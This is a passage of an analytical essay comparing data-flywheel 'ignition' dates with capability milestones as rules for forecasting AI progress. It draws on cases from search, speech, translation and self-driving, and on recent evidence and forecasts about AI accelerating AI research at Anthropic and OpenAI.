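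Another problem with estimates of r is that some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a new network design makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large runs 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers the design and then uses a thousand times as much computing power, it will credit its researchers with the larger gain. During an explosion the number of chips would be almost fixed, so the gain would be closer to the smaller figure.

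The correction is to test new algorithms with the previous year's amount of computing. In another invented example, this cuts the measured gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. Since r compares growth rates, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, so a measured r of 1.2 would really be 0.9. Davidson still considers the problem minor, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and computing grows much less in that time than in a year. But outsiders can't check this without the companies' data, which Davidson wants them to publish.

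### How the research loop differs from a flywheel

The same mathematics describes the research loop and a data flywheel, but the research loop's inputs are research work and computing instead of users' data. A company can run more copies of its AI researchers whenever it has spare chips, so it would run short of chips before researchers.

More data moves a product along its existing learning curve, while a better method reduces error for any given amount of data, as happened in translation and speech. The research loop produces such methods, so it could escape the limit that Farboodi and Veldkamp's model sets on growth from data alone.

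The two loops overlap inside AI companies, whose researchers use AI all day. When a model chooses a poor experiment, its developers can see the failure and build training tasks to correct it. The researchers' sessions are deployment data for the work that the research loop needs. An AI company with no outside customers could still collect this data, but it would need another way to pay for chips.

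### Evidence that the research loop has started

The best evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, described by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal records and interviewing about 15 employees. They measured progress mainly with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's scores had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

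METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra pointed out that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Readers can examine some of the evidence that progress sped up, but they have to trust METR about the cause.

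The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures and also attributed it to reasoning models.

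Both explanations could be right, but about different months. A new training method would raise the pace once, whereas a strengthening research loop would keep raising it. Another year of scores should help distinguish between the two.

If METR is right, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra reasons that capability grows through both better algorithms and more computing. If the two normally contribute equally and computing keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the company has no extra chips for experiments, tripling the pace of improvement takes nine times the labour. Under other reasonable assumptions, the figure can be as low as four. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives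 at a very uncertain estimate of ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

Lifland and colleagues report that Anthropic has also shared a graph of how the share of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation has changed. Such a graph measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work goes. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would speed up by only a third.

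### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

OpenAI's evidence uses a different measure, pretraining loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before reinforcement learning and the other later stages of training. Pachocki published the scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

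A research loop might produce such a sharp change, but a loss curve doesn't show what caused it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss had barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation. OpenAI also acknowledged that its test sample was small.

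Loss also missed much of the progress made in those flat years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and emphasised the same gap between loss and capability. A forecaster relying on loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI made almost no progress from 2023 to late 2025.

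### Can AI choose the right experiments?

An automated researcher has to choose experiments as well as write the code. Good choices matter more when chips are scarce, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments partly makes up for a fixed number of chips.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic took difficult moments from its researchers' sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

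Models have done less well at judging whole proposals. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that experienced researchers would agree with the benchmark's preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Safety proposals are hard to judge even for experts, so the gap may not appear in research with clear measures of success.

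### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's November update turns METR's estimate into dates. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which is about what 80% of a doubling comes to. That was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Their main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They dated it in several ways:

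| Method | Date of the milestone |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming an explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
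| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic's own staff, so they are less independent than they look, and an error about one company would affect most of the table. If nostalgebraist is right that reasoning training caused the acceleration, the February date loses its basis. The full model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November, even with the most aggressive forecaster's settings. Lifland and colleagues couldn't firmly establish why it had been wrong, but they then used it to produce the earliest date in the table.

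Their forecasts assume that companies don't deliberately slow down. Cotra also warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Pachocki wrote that a burst of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

Reed could accept every date in the table and still expect a slow takeoff, because all of them concern AI research. The forecasts conflict over what comes next. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform the best human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Even if AI reached the research milestone on the earliest date in the table, it would have only about ten months before 2028 to learn everything else, and the later dates would leave a few months or none. Forethought allows about a year after the explosion for most work in competitive industries, while Reed expects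 deployment to be long and difficult, one industry after another. If AI automates its own research in 2027 but remains poor at jobs for which companies have no records, Reed's account will look much stronger.

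## The two forecasting rules tested on the four cases

If ignition dates are useful for forecasting AI, they should have predicted later outcomes in search, translation, speech and driving better than capability milestones. The four fields don't share an obvious outcome to predict, so for search, translation and speech the table uses the year when published evidence showed software doing the job about as well as professionals on varied material. For driving, it uses the year when a company began carrying the public with nobody supervising from inside the car.

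| Product | Launch | Ignition | Launch to ignition | Outcome | Ignition to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 1998 | 2007 (2005 to 2008) | 9 years (7 to 10) | None agreed | – |
| Google Translate | 2006 | No clear ignition | – | 2025, language models match human translators in many language pairs | – |
| GOOG-411 | April 2007 | 2007 | 5 months to a year | 2022, Whisper nearly matches professional transcribers | 15 years |
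| Google Voice Search | November 2008 | By January 2011 | At most 26 months | Same as above | 11 to 14 years |
| Tesla | October 2015 | 2021 | About 6 years | January 2026, taxis without a monitor | About 4.5 years |
| Waymo | 2020 | No documented ignition | – | 2020, driverless taxis | – |

Only speech and Tesla have a lag between ignition and outcome, and the lag for speech is about three times as long. Search has no outcome because nobody has defined human-level web search. Translation and Waymo reached the outcome without a documented ignition, so the ignition rule would never have produced a forecast for either.

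Even the 15-year lag in speech doesn't measure how long a flywheel takes to produce the outcome. Google's flywheel started in 2007, but Whisper, which reached the outcome in 2022, learned from audio on the web rather than from Google's flywheel. Tesla is the only case where the loop that started may also have produced the outcome.

### Six conditions for ignition

The lag between launch and ignition varies even more, from five months to ten years. Six conditions help explain why:

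| Condition | Where it held | Where it was weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| The product is useful while still flawed | Search, phone directories, driver assistance | Driverless taxis |
| Users' behaviour reveals quality | Clicks, callers' reactions, drivers taking over | Readers of translations |
| The company may keep the data | Search logs, early voice recordings | Human review of voice recordings after 2019 |
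| The method can absorb the data | Navboost's table, deep speech networks | GOOG-411's acoustic model, hand-written driving code |
| The company can release and test quickly | Search, speech | Driverless cars |
| The product has room to improve | Rare queries, noisy speech | Popular queries |

Being able to tell from users' behaviour whether the output was right best explains which flywheels started. Google ran search, speech and translation at the same time, with plenty of users, money and good engineers in all three. Translation mainly lacked that signal, and its flywheel is the only one of the three that never clearly started.

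The first condition separates Tesla from Waymo. Tesla could sell flawed software because a driver was there to correct it. Waymo couldn't safely put the public in a flawed driverless car, so it had to solve most of the problem with data it paid for before it could get any from passenger trips.

These six conditions come from the same cases they explain, so their fit with those cases is expected. Chatbots and coding agents offer a partial check. ChatGPT gets weak signals from its users and has no documented ignition, as the conditions would predict. Cursor's Composer seems to meet all six, yet its best published test showed quality gains of only 2–3%. The conditions may therefore be necessary for ignition but not sufficient.

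### Microsoft's two parity claims

Researchers can disagree about whether a system has reached a milestone, even though milestones look easier to date than ignition. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, October 2016) reported that Microsoft's software had matched professional transcribers on recorded phone calls. In Switchboard, a collection of conversations between strangers, the software got 5.8% of words wrong and the transcribers got 5.9% wrong. In CallHome, where friends and relatives talk more casually, the software got 11.0% wrong and the transcribers got 11.3% wrong.

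Researchers had usually put the human error rate at 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced this figure to a "personal communication" of unknown origin. To get a better estimate, they added the recordings to a commercial transcription firm's weekly work without comment. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected it, as usual.

IBM then repeated the measurement with more careful transcribers. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had three people transcribe the calls, listening to the audio three or four times, and a fourth check their work. The best transcriber got 5.1% of words wrong on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Compared with that person, Microsoft's software was slightly worse on Switchboard and made about 60% more errors on CallHome.

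The Switchboard dispute is over a small number of errors. On the test's roughly 21,400 words, Microsoft's software made about 21 fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers and about 150 more than IBM's best transcriber. The test was also unusually easy for software, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training data.

Microsoft made a similar claim about translation in March 2018. Bilingual raters scored translations one sentence at a time, from 0 to 100. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for the software and for human translators. Under this definition, a smaller test is easier to pass because it is less likely to detect a real difference. Hassan and colleagues warned that their result might not carry over to other languages or kinds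 of text.

Five months later, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators. When judging single sentences for accuracy, the translators preferred the software 103 times and the human translator 86 times, a difference that could easily be chance. On whole articles, they preferred the human 104 times and the software 74 times. One article was about a WeChat service for getting a parked car moved. The software gave the service three different names, one of which had "Twitter" in place of "WeChat", and nobody reading a single sentence could have noticed the inconsistency.

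Both Microsoft teams described their tests carefully, and the translation team published its data, which made the rebuttal possible. But a forecaster who starts counting from "human parity" has to decide whether to compare speech software with ordinary or careful transcribers, and whether to judge translations as single sentences or whole articles. Those choices can move the starting date by years.

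### Adding lags to milestones

Driving reached its milestone much earlier. In November 2007 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars on the streets of a closed air force base. The cars had to cover about 60 miles while obeying traffic rules and avoiding other vehicles, but the course had no pedestrians or traffic lights. Six teams finished. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public 13 years later.

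If Microsoft's claims count as the milestones for speech and translation, those fields took six and seven years to reach the outcomes in the first table. The milestone rule can then forecast the later cases from the earlier ones, using only lags that had already ended when the forecast was made. The ignition rule allows just one such test:

| Year and subject of the forecast | Calculation | Forecast | Actual | Error |
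|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, speech | Milestone in 2016 plus driving's 13 years | 2029 | 2022 | 7 years too late |
| 2020, translation | Milestone in 2018 plus driving's 13 years | 2031 | 2025 | 6 years too late |
| 2022, translation | Milestone in 2018 plus 9.5 years, the average of driving and speech | 2027 or 2028 | 2025 | 2 to 3 years too late |
| 2022, Tesla's taxis | Ignition in 2021 plus speech's 15 years | 2036 | 2026 | 10 years too late |

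The milestone rule did better, though four forecasts are too few to be strong evidence. The result also depends on which event counts as the outcome for speech. If it is Microsoft's 2016 claim, the lag after ignition falls from 15 years to nine, and the forecast for Tesla moves to 2030, only four years too late.

All four forecasts were too late because the later cases moved faster than the earlier ones. A forecast that applies lags from older technologies to the AI of 2026 could easily be too late for the same reason.

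### What researchers expected in 2016

When a milestone is still in the future, a forecaster also has to predict its date. The best record of such predictions comes from a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, published a year later. Each of 32 tasks went to a random subset of the researchers, who estimated when AI would be able to do it. The table gives the year by which they thought there was an even chance:

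| Task | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | Met by February 2023 | About a year too late, or more |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual | 2024 | Not met by February 2023, met by 2025 | About a year at most |
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by February 2023 | At least 3 years too early |
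| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 | At least a year too early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | All 12 problems solved in December 2025 | About 24 years too late |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | AI proofs in peer-reviewed journals in 2026 | Probably decades too late |

Levermore (2023) judged all 32 tasks and counted ten as feasible by February 2023, where the researchers had expected about nine. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared gap between a forecast's probability and what happened, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The score would have been worse if they had divided or multiplied all their expected times by 1.5.

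The researchers were much better at guessing how many tasks AI would master than which ones. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance, or nine in 32, would have scored 0.22. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Levermore's method rounded their probabilities down, which may have made their score a little worse than it should have been.

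Mathematics produced by far the biggest errors. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how the company's software solved eight of the Putnam problems within the exam time and the other four afterwards. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that by May 2026 Axiom was publishing ordinary mathematical papers together with proofs that a computer could check. The survey's milestone also required AI to choose which theorems to prove, so a strict judge might not count it as met yet, but 2059 was clearly far too late.

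The ignition rule wouldn't have helped with mathematics either, because a forecaster using it would have looked for deployment data. A computer can check a formal proof, so a company can produce as much practice material as it can afford without any users.

The wording of a distant milestone also made a large difference in the survey. On average, the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. A separate group was asked a logically similar question about every occupation, and their answer was 122 years.

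### Ten years of forecasts from Tesla's fleet

Elon Musk has made more public forecasts from a data flywheel than anyone else. In April 2019, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year* reported, Musk argued that Tesla had a huge advantage because 500,000 cars would soon be collecting data for it. Some of Musk's and Tesla's forecasts since 2015 are specific enough to score:

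| Date | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Full autonomy in about two years | First taxis without a monitor in January 2026 | At least 8 years too early |
| July 2016 | Worldwide approval after about 6 billion miles, with the fleet driving 3 million a day | Still no worldwide approval in December 2026 | Nearly 5 years too early so far |
| April 2019 | More than a million cars ready to drive themselves in 2020 | 1,958 robotaxis registered in Texas by 4 December 2026, not all of them in service | More than 5 years too early, and the fleet is still tiny by comparison |
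| January 2026 | Safe unsupervised driving needs about 10 billion miles of training data | Fleet passed 10 billion miles in 2026, but customers still had to supervise their cars | The mileage came without the outcome |

*Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reported the first forecast, and Fortune (2019) reported the one about a million cars. The 2016 forecast, from Tesla's *Master Plan, Part Deux*, is the most useful because it includes the figures behind it. At three million miles a day, the fleet would take 2,000 days to cover six billion miles, reaching that total in early 2022, or sooner if the fleet grew.

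All of these forecasts were too optimistic, but Musk was not following the ignition rule. He made the first three before Tesla's ignition in 2021, and in them he treated having the data as nearly the same as having learned from it. He also had cars to sell, so his forecasts weren't neutral. A more careful forecaster would have waited until 2021 and, if speech was the guide, would then have been too pessimistic.

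A more basic problem with the mileage targets is that nothing special happens to a learning curve at 10 billion miles. Even with an exponent of 0.3, about what Baidu measured in speech, going from 6 billion miles to 10 billion would remove only 14% of the errors. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) explains that Musk named the 10 billion figure in a discussion of how far behind the chipmaker NVIDIA was. According to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), Tesla's supervised fleet went from 14 million miles a day at the start of the year to 29 million in late April, and then passed the target.

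A forecast can also use a loop correctly without giving a date. In 2008, Jim Glass correctly predicted that Voice Search's recordings would improve the recogniser, but his prediction would have been just as correct if the improvement had taken ten years.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Musk was too optimistic, but some careful forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, March 2026), Cotra reported that a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, and raised the guess to over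 100 hours.

Cotra had also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, five with about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored them in mid-August:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Match a ten-year-old at Pokémon: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
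| Organising | Plan a child's party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100: clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality short film: not done |
| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent long text game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: ambiguous |

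Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than expected. AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, but only roughly on schedule in video and organising. The 2016 survey had also erred most in mathematics. Cotra had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which AI tends to do better on, so the list probably overstates progress on messier work.

Other forecasters revised in the same direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubled its author's probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, before the later revisions. An unbiased forecaster should be about as surprised by fast progress as by slow progress, so repeated revisions in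 one direction suggest that the original forecasts were too cautious. These forecasters rely on some of the same evidence, so their revisions aren't independent of each other.

Milestones can also become impossible to measure when forecasters most need them. METR's 12-hour estimate for February's model had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few tasks that were hard enough. In March, Cotra doubted that METR could build harder tasks quickly enough to keep up for the rest of the year.

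### Four cases, mostly from one company

The two rules are compared on a very small and unusual sample. Google built the search, translation and speech products, and Waymo began as a Google project. These projects shared money, engineers and sometimes data. For example, Google's typed searches helped train its speech recogniser. The four cases are therefore not independent, and they hardly include companies with less money and fewer users.

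The four cases mostly leave out loops that failed. Suppose 50 products reach ignition and ten become famous because they succeed within five years. Someone who studies only those ten will conclude that success follows ignition within five years, even if the other 40 never succeed. Cliqz is the closest example here to those 40. It closed even though its users' clicks had brought its results for popular queries up to Google's level.

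Success also affects which loops anyone can document. The public learned how Navboost works because Google became so dominant that the government sued it and its engineers had to testify. A failed search engine would not face a monopoly suit, so if its loop ignited, the public may never find out.

Hindsight also affects the dates, because ignition requires a "substantial" share of improvement and a share is easier to call substantial once the product has succeeded. Navboost's details came out 16 years after ignition, when language models trained on public text had already taken over much of the work. The evidence for speech was public within about a year. Tesla described its loop while the loop was running, but never measured how much the data helped.

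### Measuring the loop's speed

The best argument for the ignition rule is that it helps explain whether a product will keep improving, which a milestone can't do because it is a single measurement. Google's search engine had been public for nine years when clicks became its most important ingredient. Its quality at launch gave no reason to expect that, but a forecaster who knew about the loop would at least have expected further progress.

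A forecaster could also measure how fast the present loop is working instead of borrowing lags from other technologies. GOOG-411 gained about three points per doubling of transcribed calls, so its engineers could have predicted in late 2007 that eight times as many calls would add about nine points, without knowing how long search had taken. Similarly, Allcott and colleagues' estimate of half a point per doubling implies that a search engine with plenty of data will improve slowly.

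Those forecasts hold only while the method stays the same. In 2012 a deep network beat Google's older speech model with far less data, and no one could have predicted that from GOOG-411's measurements. So measuring the speed corrects the dates but doesn't predict changes of method, which decided most of these cases.

### Combining the two rules

The rules answer different parts of the same question. A milestone defines how good the product has to be, while a measured loop shows how fast it is getting there. If E is the error rate now, T is the error rate at which the outcome becomes possible and b is the learning curve's exponent, then the data have to grow by a factor of

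(E / T)^(1/b)

Suppose a product has an error rate of 8%, needs to reach 4%, and doubles its data every year (all numbers here are invented):

| Assumption | Data needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.3 | 10 times as much | 3.3 years |
| b = 0.2 | 32 times as much | 5 years |
| b = 0.3, and a new method immediately cuts the error by 30% | 3 times as much | 1.6 years |
| b = 0.3, and safety tests delay release by a year | 10 times as much | 4.3 years |

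A wrong exponent, a new method or a delay can each change the answer by a year or more. To use the combined rule, a forecaster would therefore have to track:

- The error rate in real use, and the rate at which the outcome becomes possible. The parity disputes show that both depend on who does the measuring.
- How much worse the product gets when its developers train it without some of its deployment data.
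- How quickly useful data arrive, which can be very different from how quickly miles or clicks do.
- Whether a new method or another source of data is succeeding on similar problems.
- How long permission, testing and regulators hold up each release.

Eric Lehman's email of December 2018 is the best argument for watching similar problems. Lehman based his forecast on deep learning's success in other fields rather than extrapolating from Google's click loop. It was probably the most accurate forecast in any of the four cases, and it used neither an ignition date nor a human-parity test.

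The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts already combine a measured speed with a milestone, but for the AI research loop rather than a data flywheel. In the older fields, no company published all the numbers on the list while its loop was running, so nobody can check how well a combined rule would have worked.
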